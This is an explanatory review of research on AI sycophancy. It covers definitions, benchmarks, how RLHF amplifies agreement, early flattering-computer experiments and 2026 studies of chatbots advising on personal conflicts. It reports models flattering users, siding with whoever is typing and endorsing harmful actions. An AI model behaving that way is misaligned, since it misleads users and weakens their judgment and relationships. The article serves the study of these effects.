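# How people respond to flattery and agreement from AI assistants

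## What counts as flattery and agreement from a machine

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often compliment users, side with their opinions and reassure them about their feelings. Researchers call this sycophancy when an assistant does it more than the situation warrants. Computer scientists mostly measure how often models behave this way, while psychologists and specialists in human–computer interaction measure how it affects users. In a 1997 laboratory experiment, people liked a computer more when it flattered them, even when they knew they had not earned the praise. Public interest grew in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the replies had become too flattering.

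Suppose a user types: "My best friend forgot my birthday, so I'm skipping her wedding next month, and I won't tell her until the morning. That's fair, right?"

The assistant could answer, "You know your own worth, and you explain yourself so clearly." This is flattery, praise given whether or not the user deserves it. It leaves open whether skipping the wedding is a good idea.

An AI assistant agrees with a user when it takes their side on a claim, an opinion or an action. For example, it could tell a user who would rather not go somewhere, "Yes, that's fair. Don't go." This reply agrees with the user without complimenting them.

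Validation means telling users that their feelings, views or actions are reasonable. An assistant that says "Of course you're hurt, anyone would be" validates only the feeling. If it adds "and staying away makes sense", it also validates the user's plan, which is hard to tell from agreeing with it.

Or the assistant could challenge the user: "Missing a wedding is a lot worse than forgetting a birthday. Would you forgive her for this?"

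Real replies mix these. For example, "You're obviously a loyal friend, which is why I think you'd regret this" flatters and challenges the user at once. Evidence from inside the models also suggests that praise and agreement are separate. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) used sums and simple facts that the models could be shown to answer correctly. If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, a model can echo the error, call the user brilliant, do both or do neither. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity for each behaviour, then strengthened or weakened one pattern at a time. Increasing praise barely changed agreement, and vice versa. Agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones also had different patterns in the later stages of processing. These findings don't show how people react to praise as opposed to agreement, but they do mean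 that a developer could remove one and leave the other.

### How much is too much

The word "warranted" makes the definition of sycophancy hard to apply. In arithmetic, researchers can check agreement against the right answer. For other tasks they need a different standard, and they have tried several.

One way to identify sycophancy is to compare a model's feedback on the same text with and without a hint of the user's preference. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) did this with arguments, poems and mathematics in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When they added the hint, the feedback shifted towards what the user wanted, even though the quality of the text hadn't changed.

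The wedding message needs a different definition, because the user has made no factual claim and has no text to grade. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term social sycophancy for affirming the user's actions, perspective or self-image, rather than agreeing with a factual claim. An assistant can affirm a user while disagreeing with them. If a user worries about having done something wrong and the assistant replies that they did nothing wrong, it has contradicted their stated belief but told them what they hoped to hear.

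Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared models with human advice-givers in *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark for social sycophancy. On open-ended advice questions, models validated the user in 72% of replies and humans in 22%. Many of the human replies came from Reddit, whose commenters may well be blunter than a friend would be, so some of the gap could reflect the models' ordinary tact.

The same benchmark has a better test that avoids the problem, because it can detect flattery without settling who was right. In the wedding case, the bride would write in as well. If the assistant tells the user that skipping the wedding is fine and tells the bride that she is right to be furious, it is siding with whoever is typing. The researchers took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit readers had cleared the original poster, had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the wrongdoer's point of view, and asked models for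 a verdict on both versions. The models cleared both parties in 48% of pairs.

### The experts do not agree

Researchers have not settled on one definition of AI sycophancy. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours they found by whether the sycophancy concerns the user's position or the user as a person, and whether it is expressed openly or by subtler means such as tone and omission. The counts below are numbers of papers, and one paper can appear in several cells.

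| What the reply responds to | Open form | Subtle form |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | Gives up a correct answer for the user's error (44) | Carries on without correcting a false premise (11) |
| Opinions and values | Adopts or endorses the user's view (30) | Selects evidence or framing that favours the user's view (16) |
| Abilities and character | Praises the user or their work (12) | Defers to the user or lowers its standards (1) |
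| Emotions | Endorses a feeling whether or not that is warranted (11) | Withholds feedback that might upset the user (5) |

So the literature is mostly about models caving in on facts. Flattery in the everyday sense is the subject of a dozen papers.

Ye and colleagues then asked 106 researchers in the field to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Dropping a correct answer when the user pushes back scored highest, at 2.13. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, and affirming feelings regardless of whether that is appropriate scored 1.40. Leaving out feedback that might hurt the user scored only 0.39, and expressing excitement about talking to the user scored just below zero. On average, the experts rated slanted support for a user's opinion as sycophantic whether it was open or subtle, but they rated behaviour aimed at the person as sycophantic only when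 it was open.

The experts disagreed a lot in their ratings, which the averages don't show. Although 94.3% of them thought sycophancy was a significant problem in current systems, the consistency between one expert's ratings and another's was 0.184, where 1 would be perfect. The rating scale probably caused some of this disagreement. Answers varied most on items describing good behaviour, such as presenting balanced information, and five participants said afterwards that they had been unsure what the negative end of the scale meant. The difference between open and subtle treatment of the person was also no longer statistically significant in one reanalysis, which counted all negative ratings as zero.

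Benchmarks that measure different kinds of sycophancy can rank the same model differently. SycEval, which tests whether models give way when a user disputes a fact, ranked Gemini the most sycophantic model it covered, while ELEPHANT, which concerns advice, ranked it the least. Both results can be correct. Similarly, a finding that "sycophancy" raised trust is hard to interpret without knowing what the chatbot did.

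### Why people might respond, and why models might please

The best-known explanation for why people care about praise or criticism from a machine is the thesis that computers are social actors (CASA), also called the media equation. According to this thesis, people apply the same social rules to computers as to people, without believing that computers are people. Reeves and Nass set it out at book length in *The Media Equation* (1996). They took findings from social psychology and replaced "person" with "computer". The rule that people like those who flatter them thus became a prediction that people would like computers that flatter them.

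Reeves and Nass's model case was a study of politeness toward computers. Twenty-two people took a lesson from a text-only computer, which then told them it had done a great job. Half of them evaluated the computer on the same machine and half on another across the room. Those who used the same machine rated it more favorably on 20 of 22 adjectives. All the participants used computers daily, and all denied that they would ever be polite to one. Reeves and Nass attributed the result to mindlessness, which means responding to a social cue by habit, without considering whether the source is a person. If they are right, warning people that praise is automatic should do little to reduce its effect. They allowed that people can overcome the habit with effort, so flattery might fail if it is obvious enough to make people stop and think.

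An AI assistant can be sycophantic without having a motive. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, point out that a human sycophant wants something, such as a promotion, while an assistant's sycophancy comes from its training. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers commonly refine it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers by predicting the raters' choices. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If raters even slightly favor answers that match the user's opinion, as Sharma and colleagues found in real rating data, the reward model learns to score agreement higher and the assistant learns to agree more often.

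In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on human ratings makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time and otherwise corrects it. If every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correction, agreement rises to about 40% with β at 1 and 65% with β at 2. If corrections score one point higher instead, agreement falls to about 8% with β at 1. Training on human ratings therefore doesn't always increase flattery, and moderate training has little effect on a model that almost never agrees with the false belief to begin with. In the paper's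 computational experiments, however, agreeing answers often scored higher than corrections.

### What the studies measure

Much of the research measures only how models behave. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues identified five core ways of measuring sycophancy and objected that the research did not evaluate how people perceive it. Experiments on users do study people's responses, but they measure quite different things, which summaries often fail to distinguish.

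After the chat in the wedding example, an experimenter could ask whether the user enjoyed talking to the assistant (liking), how good the advice was (rated quality), whether they would rely on it (trust) and whether they would use it again (intention to return). These questions all measure the user's opinion of the assistant. The experimenter could also ask how sure the user now is of being in the right (certainty) and whether their view of the friend has shifted (changed opinion). Studies of politics often measure changed opinion as attitude extremity, which is how far a stated opinion lies from the middle of the scale. Finally, the experimenter could record behaviour, such as whether the user goes to the wedding.

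A result on one of these measures does not settle another. The user might like the assistant very much and still go to the wedding. Someone already at the end of an opinion scale can't become more extreme but can become more certain. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic replies higher in quality but became less willing to repair a quarrel, so a satisfaction survey alone would have made the sycophantic assistant look like the better product. People who say on a questionnaire that they are willing to apologise may also not do so.

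People's views of a chatbot also vary with the kind of sycophancy they perceive. Rehani, de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had people rate conversations between a chatbot and a user, and split perceived sycophancy into three parts. Excitement was associated with favourable views of the chatbot and obsequiousness with unfavourable ones, while uncritical agreement had no clear association with either. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, graded replies by how much validation they contained and found that trust and perceived competence rose and then fell as validation increased. A plausible reason is perceived authenticity, meaning how sincere users judge the replies to be. A study that compares only two levels of validation could therefore find that trust rises or falls, depending on the levels chosen.

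### How the experiments work

Most of the evidence on users comes from experiments that randomly assign participants to a sycophantic chatbot or a comparison group. Without random assignment, a finding that users of agreeable chatbots are very sure of themselves would mean little, because confident people may seek out such chatbots. With random assignment and enough participants, the groups start out roughly alike, so the chatbot is the likely cause of any difference that appears. The politeness that Reeves and Nass found may lead people to overrate any chatbot that asks for a rating, but it should inflate both groups' scores and is therefore unlikely to explain a difference between them.

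Many of the recent experiments are also preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Measuring seven outcomes and reporting only the two that worked can make noise look like a discovery. A public plan makes this easier to catch, but it doesn't fix a badly chosen question or an unrealistic task.

To compare results across different scales, researchers often use the effect size d, the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). If trust ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the groups differ by 0.3 points, d is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small and about 0.8 is large, but the groups overlap a good deal even at 0.8. With bell-shaped scores, a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower one about 71% of the time when d is 0.8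 and 56% of the time when d is 0.2. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that using its baseline assistant improved accuracy on objective tasks by 0.12 standard deviations. With a large enough sample, an effect of that size can be statistically significant without being important.

The measured effect of sycophancy can also depend on which assistant the sycophantic one is compared with. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared it with a neutral assistant, which gives several perspectives without siding with or against the user. Some of their studies added a challenging assistant, told to question the user's view and offer counterarguments. All versions had the same instructions on tone and style. If users rated the sycophantic assistant 5.0 out of 7, the neutral one 4.7 and the challenging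 one 4.0, a study that compared only the sycophantic and challenging assistants would report a gap of one point, most of it due to dislike of being challenged rather than pleasure in agreement.

Some studies instead use a default assistant, an ordinary commercial model with no special instructions. This is closest to real life, but ordinary models are already quite sycophantic by ELEPHANT's measures, so the contrast with a deliberately sycophantic version may be too small. The default also varies with how people reach the model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports different levels of social sycophancy in the consumer app and in the programming interface that researchers commonly use.

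## Laboratory experiments with flattering computers, 1997 to 2010

Psychologists studied flattery from computers long before computers could hold a conversation. In the best-known experiment, *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people helped a computer guess animals. Miura and Nittono later used the same game and describe it in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*. The participant thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions and then made a guess. If the guess was right, the participant thought of another animal. If it was wrong, the participant typed in a new question to help the computer do better next time. For example, if the computer guessed a horse when the answer was a zebra, "Does it have stripes?" would be a useful question.

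Some participants then saw a compliment on the question they had written. Fogg and Nass told the sincere praise group that the computer had grounds for its compliments. They told the flattery group that the computer had no grounds, so these participants knew they would get compliments regardless of the quality of their questions. Everyone else got generic feedback. Comparing flattery with generic feedback tests whether praise has any effect, and comparing it with sincere praise tests whether knowing that the praise is empty changes the effect.

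Participants then answered a questionnaire about their mood, their performance, the interaction and the computer. Miura and Nittono took many of their questions from it. These all asked for opinions: how capable and important people had felt during the task, whether they thought they had done better than other participants, and how insightful, intelligent and useful they found the computer.

The flattered participants felt better than those who got generic feedback, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer more highly. Participants who got sincere praise responded much like those who got flattery. Nass and Yen, in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, describe what seems to be the same experiment and add that people thought the flattering computer was as smart as the accurate one, even though the researchers had told them it couldn't evaluate anything.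 Nass and Yen concluded that people should praise each other freely, even when they aren't sure the praise is accurate.

A sample of 41 people is weak support for these conclusions. If Fogg and Nass split them evenly, each group had about 14 members. With groups that small, a standard comparison of two averages reaches statistical significance only if they differ by almost 0.8 standard deviations. If the true effect of flattery was d = 0.5, a respectable size for a psychology experiment, the study had about a one in four chance of detecting it, and any significant result would have overstated the effect by at least half. The rise in all four kinds of rating adds little evidence, since people in a good mood tend to rate everything higher.

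The claim that flattery works as well as sincere praise has even weaker support. If the two groups had given identical average ratings, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still have run from roughly −0.8 to +0.8 standard deviations, so sincere praise could have been much more effective without the experiment showing it. Fogg and Nass also concluded that flattery from computers has the same general effects as flattery from people, but no participant received flattery from a person, and they compared their results only with the psychological literature.

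### Why flattery works between people

Earlier research gave experimenters good reason to expect that flattery from computers would have an effect. Miura and Nittono cite studies from the 1970s and 1980s in which flattery improved people's mood, even when they knew the compliments were false. Flattered people also tended to like the flatterer and to think more highly of the flatterer's own performance. However, they did not like the flatterer more when the flatterer was obviously trying to win favour.

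The usual explanation is self-enhancement, the wish to think well of oneself. A compliment partly satisfies that wish, and some of the pleasure carries over to whoever gave it. Chan and Sengupta (2010) tested this idea with a department store advertisement that complimented readers on their taste. Readers could easily see the store's motive, and they took it into account in their considered opinions of the store. Their gut reactions were more favourable, which suggests that these were not adjusted for the flattery's insincerity.

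Chan and Sengupta then asked some participants to think about their own faults or strengths before seeing the advertisement. People should need a compliment more after thinking about their faults and less after thinking about their strengths. Participants' gut reactions followed this pattern, which supports self-enhancement as the cause. The American Marketing Association's summary of the research, *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*, advises salespeople to compliment even customers they barely know. It describes feelings measured immediately after the compliment, so it doesn't show how long they last.

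Chan and Sengupta found that people adjust for insincerity when they give considered, written answers. Fogg and Nass's participants gave answers of this kind, but flattery still raised the ratings. A likely reason is that the guessing program was not being used to sell anything. Participants had learned that its praise was baseless, but they had no reason to think that anyone was using the praise to get something from them. The 1997 result is therefore weak evidence of how people respond when they suspect that a company has made its product flattering to keep them as customers.

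The effect of a compliment also depends on who gives it. According to *Poisoned Praise*, people in powerful positions sometimes discount compliments from subordinates and think worse of the subordinates for giving them. So even between people, flattery has no single effect that flattery from a computer could be expected to share.

### The animal game again

In *Experience as a moderator of the media equation* (Johnson, Gardner and Wiles, 2004), which used the animal game, flattery from a computer improved the mood of experienced computer users and raised their opinion of the computer's performance. Inexperienced users didn't show this pattern. The result was the opposite of what most computer users had expected when the researchers informally surveyed them before the experiment. They thought experienced users would be the least likely to treat a computer like a person.

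This result differs from the 1997 result in two ways. The effect appeared in only some participants, and according to Miura and Nittono, flattery did not make even those participants like the computer more. The comparison between experienced and inexperienced users is also weaker than the comparison between kinds of feedback, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to years of computer use. Experienced users may have differed in other ways, such as age or confidence.

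*Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (Johnson and Gardner, 2005), by two of the same researchers, reports that experienced users in the earlier study tended to believe the computer was telling the truth. If so, they may have enjoyed the flattery because they thought they had earned it. That would be much less surprising than enjoying praise they knew to be empty.

Miura and Nittono used the animal game with 60 students at Hiroshima University. They told the students that they were helping to train an artificial intelligence, that it was still poor at guessing, and that its feedback was random. In each of 12 rounds, the student thought of a mammal and answered ten questions about it. If the computer then guessed wrong, the student typed in a new question. The computer mostly replied with compliments in one group, such as "You're pretty good at making up questions!", and mostly with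 criticism in another. In the third group it made no comment. No group received sincere praise. The researchers excluded ten students who had given extreme answers and analysed the other 50.

| Average result | Flattery | Criticism | No comment | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for the computer (1–7) | 4.61 | 3.69 | 4.58 | Yes |
| Calmness (3–12) | 8.59 | 7.31 | 7.25 | Yes |
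| Positive mood (3–12) | 6.82 | 6.31 | 5.95 | No |
| Own performance (1–10) | 4.51 | 3.46 | 4.19 | No |
| Computer's performance (1–10) | 3.43 | 3.82 | 4.31 | No |
| Further animals the student offered to describe | 4.65 | 5.38 | 3.55 | No |

The students liked the flattering computer no more than the one that made no comment. The groups differed in liking only because criticism made the computer less popular. Flattery left students calmer, by more than a standard deviation. They gave the flattering computer the lowest rating for performance, although that difference could easily be chance.

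This experiment is one of the few to use the same task as Fogg and Nass, and it did not reproduce the result that people usually cite. It doesn't refute their study, because it had only about 17 students in each group and could have missed a moderate effect on liking. Also, two of every twelve messages in the flattery condition were critical.

Miura and Nittono also asked students how much they thought the feedback reflected their performance. On a ten-point scale, the flattered students averaged 4.71, even though the researchers had told them the feedback was random. Many of them apparently half believed the praise. Fogg and Nass's participants may have done the same, in which case their experiment tested praise that people doubted rather than praise they knew to be worthless.

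### Whether flattery changes what people do

Lee (2008) used a trivia game to test whether people will take a flattering computer's advice, which a questionnaire can't show. The computer sometimes suggested that a player's answer was wrong and let the player change it. Lee told players beforehand that the computer might be mistaken. Some players received only factual feedback, while others also received praise. Lee also varied whether the computer communicated through text with a cartoon character or through a synthetic voice, and whether it appeared male or female, and compared men's responses with women's.

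According to Miura and Nittono, Lee's participants thought better of the computer when it flattered them, as Fogg and Nass would have predicted, but the flattery did not make them more willing to change an answer when the computer suggested it.

Miura and Nittono also found no sign that flattery increased the computer's influence when they ran a simpler version of Lee's game with 72 students. It had 25 questions with two answers each, and on seven of them the computer urged the student to reconsider. Flattered students changed their answer 1.2 times on average, compared with 2.1 times for students who got no comments, though that difference could be due to chance.

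In this version, flattery even lowered students' ratings of the computer. They gave the flattering computer an average of 3.52 out of 7 on traits such as being responsible and sensible, compared with 4.11 for the computer that made no comments. Some wrote that the feedback was hard to believe or had made them angry. Miura and Nittono suspect that the students took it as sarcasm, which is plausible because one of the messages that could follow a wrong answer expressed surprise that someone like the student had missed the question.

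*How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) describes an experiment in which people gave more help to a computer that had helped them than to a different computer, and worked longer and better for it. Fogg and Nass presented this as an advance on their earlier studies, including the one on flattery, which had shown changes in attitude but not in behaviour. People may cooperate more with a computer that helps them than with one that only compliments them, though no experiment described here compared the two directly.

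### Praise, blame and reading between the lines

Praise from a person can be discouraging. If a teacher gushes over a child for solving an easy sum, the child may conclude that the teacher expected very little. A teacher who is annoyed by a mistake may be implying that the child could have done better. Meyer, Mittag and Engler found a paradoxical relationship of this kind between the praise or blame that students received and how able they thought they were in a 1986 study.

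Mishra (2006), in *Affective feedback from computers*, essentially repeated that experiment with computers in place of human evaluators. Participants responded to praise and blame, as CASA predicts, but they took the feedback at face value and seemed unwilling to think as deeply about the intentions behind it as people do with a human evaluator. This departs from the claim that flattery from computers and from people has the same effects. It suggests that a computer's praise might sometimes work better than a person's, because people are less inclined to question the intentions behind it.

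In *Criticism or Praise*, Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf (2004) reported contrary results from an experiment in which a computer gave 134 people praise or criticism, by voice or in text. People who received criticism in text reported more motivation and a higher opinion of their own ability, remembered more, and thought the computer was more intelligent. Bracken and colleagues had predicted such reactions from research on communication between people, which would mean that participants did infer something from a computer's criticism. It isn't clear why the two experiments' results differ, but both give reason to doubt that praise always raises people's confidence and criticism always lowers it.

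Nass found a similar trade-off in another experiment. In Nass and Yen's account, people thought a computer that criticised was more intelligent than one that praised, but they liked the critical one less. People in the same study could therefore like a flattering assistant but rate its competence poorly.

In *AI's Honey Trap* (2024), written after chatbots arrived, Mishra returned to the 2006 experiment and warned that AI systems that praise people and mirror their beliefs would make genuine disagreement harder to encounter. The worry is reasonable, but the early experiments can't fully support it because they tested praise, not agreement. In Lee's trivia game, for example, the computer flattered players but also sometimes told them they were wrong. Sun and Wang later varied praise and agreement separately in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025).

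### Habit, humanlike machines, or just a nice feeling

Researchers have offered two main explanations for people's social responses to computers. One is mindlessness, or responding out of habit, which Reeves and Nass favoured. The other is anthropomorphism. On this view, people enjoy a computer's compliment because, at some level, they attribute human qualities to the computer, such as a mind or a personality.

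If flattery from a computer works because people anthropomorphize the machine, it should work better when the computer seems more human. If people respond out of habit, a plain text message may be enough.

Lee tested the first prediction, that flattery works better from a more humanlike computer, in *The more humanlike, the better* (2010). Participants again played a trivia game with a computer that either flattered them or gave generic feedback. The computer spoke in either a synthetic voice or recorded human speech. The human voice did not make flattery more effective. This counts against anthropomorphism as an explanation if the recorded voice made the computer seem more human to the players.

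The evidence doesn't establish that mindlessness is the right explanation. The finding that flattery affected only experienced users fits it fairly well, because habits grow with practice and a novice may still be paying close attention to the machine. But the finding would fit equally well if experienced users believed the praise. Mishra's finding that people took feedback at face value is also ambiguous. They may not have thought about the source at all, or may have thought about it and correctly decided that a computer has no hidden intentions.

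A simpler explanation, self-enhancement, requires no social rule. It implies that people enjoy reading good things about themselves, even in a fortune cookie, which no one treats as a person. This would account for the calmer mood of Miura and Nittono's students, who didn't like the flattering computer any better. It explains less well the 1997 finding that flattery raised people's regard for the computer, unless their good mood also raised their ratings. The experiments from this period don't separate these possibilities. That would require comparing praise from a computer with equally pleasant news that comes from no one in particular.

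### Do people really treat computers like people?

Other researchers doubted the thesis behind the flattery experiments. Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) compared how people conversed with a computer program and with what they believed was another person. CASA suggests that the two conversations should be similar, but people behaved differently. Shechtman and Horowitz concluded that designers should not treat the two kinds of interaction as equivalent.

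This result is consistent with part of the CASA thesis, because people may prefer a flattering computer to a neutral one while behaving more sociably towards other people than towards either. Most of the classic experiments compared one computer with another, so they support the modest claim that social cues from a machine affect people. Reeves and Nass's slogan that media equal real life and Fogg and Nass's conclusion that computer flattery works like human flattery are much stronger claims. Testing them requires a comparison with a person, or with something participants take for a person. Cheng and colleagues made this comparison in their work on personal conflicts by varying whether a reply was labelled as human or AI.

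Another reply to contrary evidence is that it also shows social behaviour. Johnson and Gardner ran an experiment with 60 students, some of whom worked in a team that included a computer. They expected these students to be more open to the computer's suggestions, but found no significant differences across the whole sample. They then looked separately at the 28 students with the most computer experience and found that those who had the computer as a teammate rejected its advice more. These students rated its information 4.6 on average, compared with 6.1 among experienced students who worked alone.

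Johnson and Gardner explained this with the "black sheep effect", in which groups are especially hard on members who let them down. They called the result a clear example of people treating a computer like a person. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. It comes from about nine students per condition, in a subgroup that the researchers examined after the main analysis had failed. And if CASA can explain both accepting a teammate and rejecting one, neither outcome is much of a test of the theory. The flattery experiments have a similar problem. People sometimes like flatterers and sometimes resent them, so a prediction is useful only if researchers specify beforehand which reaction they expect.

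In *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children*, Chiasson (2004) found that children responded positively to software whether or not it included social elements based on the media equation. If people already like a program, compliments may do little to improve their opinion of it.

The most direct challenge came from Heyselaar (2023), who repeated an early CASA experiment and argued that the thesis no longer holds for desktop computers. Desktop computers were still fairly new to many people in the 1990s, and Heyselaar suggested that people may respond socially to a technology only while it is new. If so, the 1997 flattery effect might also have disappeared for desktop computers, and might return for a while with chatbots.

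Nass, by contrast, predicted in a Huffington Post interview, *Clifford Nass on 'Seductive' Tech* (Bosker, 2013), that people would respond more socially as machines became more competent and spoke more like people. Lee's experiment with recorded speech does not support this, but a recorded voice reading trivia feedback is very different from a machine that can converse. Nass also said that one of the industry's biggest mistakes was failing to design technology that praises its users.

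Repeating the flattery experiment today could help settle the matter. There appears to be no exact replication of the 1997 study, and no version that replaces the guessing program with a language model. Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012), in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, repeated parts of the reciprocity experiment, which did not involve flattery.

A language model would also make the experiment harder to run. Fogg and Nass could tell participants that the praise had nothing to do with what they typed, and the comments were short and generic enough that participants had little reason to doubt it. An AI assistant's compliments often refer to something specific that the user wrote, so even people who know that assistants praise too much can't easily tell whether they earned a particular compliment. To recreate the original comparison, researchers would have to show everyone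 the same compliments, tell some users that the model had judged their work, and tell others that it would praise anything they submitted. They would also need to check that users believed what they were told.

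## Experiments on personal conflicts

In the early experiments, computers flattered people about how well they played a game. In March 2026, Cheng and colleagues published a study in *Science* of a situation closer to how people use chatbots today, in which users describe a quarrel and are told they did nothing wrong. The researchers measured how often models side with users, then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people to test how this affects users.

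### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and August 2025:

- GPT-5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic
- Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google
- Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout from Meta
- Mistral 7B and Mistral Small 24B from Mistral
- DeepSeek-V3
- Qwen2.5 7B

All of these are now more than a year old, and newer models may behave differently.

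The researchers report that, overall, the models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. On 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, the figure was 48%. The humans, nearly all of them Reddit commenters, affirmed the user 39% of the time and the models averaged about 87%, so the 48% is a difference in percentage points, and the models affirmed users more than twice as often. The models' rates ranged from 77% for Mistral 7B to 94% for DeepSeek.

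These percentages also leave out most of the replies. GPT-4o sorted each reply into explicit approval, explicit disapproval, implicit approval or neutral. Human annotators who checked its work agreed with each other only 49% of the time when they used all four labels, so the researchers counted only explicit approval and disapproval. That excluded 57% to 86% of the AI replies, depending on the model, and 69% of the human ones.

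When the excluded replies are counted, humans explicitly disapproved of the user about 19% of the time and the models between 2% and 7%. Humans explicitly approved 12% of the time, compared with 18% for Claude and 39% for GPT-5, while Mistral 7B and Qwen approved about as often as humans or less. The gap between humans and models therefore comes more from the models disapproving less often than from them approving more often.

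The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Reddit users had blamed the poster in all 2,000 cases, but the models cleared the poster in 51% of them on average. One poster, for example, had left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch in a park with no bins. The top comment explained that visitors to such parks are expected to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

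Coin tosses would also clear half of these posters, so the 51% alone doesn't show whether the models sided with users or judged poorly. The human rate of 0% doesn't help, because the researchers chose posts in which people had already found the poster guilty. ELEPHANT's paired test gives better evidence, because coin tosses would clear both parties in only 25% of pairs, about half as often as the models did.

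Finally, the models responded to 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto work for a university. They endorsed 47% of these on average, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. GPT-5's rate of 57% is based on only 502 replies, because it took no explicit position in the other 92%.

Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University, quoted in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, thinks the study's figures are "a bit of a floor". Calacci's research has found that sycophancy tends to get worse over longer interactions, and small changes in wording can flip a model's moral verdict. Such changes could push verdicts in either direction, so only the finding about longer interactions supports treating the figures as a minimum.

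In a July 2026 letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that the experiments established a causal effect on users but questioned the comparison with humans. Meng argued that highly rated comments and expert answers may not capture real social interactions, in which people are also likely to be sycophantic (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

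Cheng and colleagues answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right baseline depends on the role people expect an assistant to play. Users often see AI as a neutral outside opinion, so the researchers compared it with strangers who had no stake in the conflict. They got similar results when paid online workers judged the posts. They left open whether friends and family would differ from the models more or less than strangers do.

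This is a fair answer for users who want an outside view, but it doesn't show that an assistant flatters people more than the friend they would otherwise have asked. Meng's objection doesn't apply to the three experiments, because they compare one AI reply with another.

### What agreement did to people

In the style experiment, 804 people imagined that they were the poster in one of four conflicts from the same forum. Reddit users had blamed the poster in all four, but GPT-4o's responses cleared them. One poster told his family that his wife was six weeks pregnant during a Christmas gathering at his brother's home. The brother's wife, who had had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, found out and cried for the rest of the day. In the other stories, a mother berated her sister for asking a teenager to cook dinner, a girl told her mother that her aunt had really raised her, and a rich relative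 gave a child presents so expensive that the child's mother felt humiliated.

Some participants read GPT-4o's actual reply, which affirmed the poster. Others read a version that GPT-4o had rewritten to defend Reddit's judgment. It began by telling them they were in the wrong. The tone also varied, with half of the replies written plainly and half written to sound like a close friend.

The label experiment, with 801 people, reused the plain replies, all written by GPT-4o. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had.

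For the live chat, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past. The researchers looked for ambiguous, fairly minor quarrels, such as going to an ex's art show without telling a partner or leaving a sibling out of a party. They excluded just over half of the recruits, who could recall nothing similar. The rest had eight exchanges with GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Both versions had to stay polite and empathic, and neither could suggest an apology or any other step unless the user asked about it.

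The agreeing version endorsed users at a realistic rate. When Cheng and colleagues had unmodified versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 continue the same conversations, those models endorsed users at similar rates. However, the experimental assistants had already shaped the conversations, which may have influenced the unmodified models' answers.

The table gives the difference, in points, between people who got agreement and people who got disapproval. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7. Performance trust is belief that the adviser is capable and dependable, and moral trust is belief that it is honest and well-meaning. All the differences were statistically significant.

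| Effect of agreement | Style experiment | Label experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair combines three statements: that the participant should apologise, do something to make things better, and change so that it wouldn't happen again. Judging by the width of the published confidence intervals, the live chat's effects were about d = 0.6 on feeling in the right and d = 0.25 on willingness to repair. In the style experiment they were about 1.3 and 0.85, very large for a single paragraph of text.

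Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one. Writing an apology is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, but nobody sent these messages. Participants were also asked to explain why they were right or wrong, and they had just read an answer to that in the reply.

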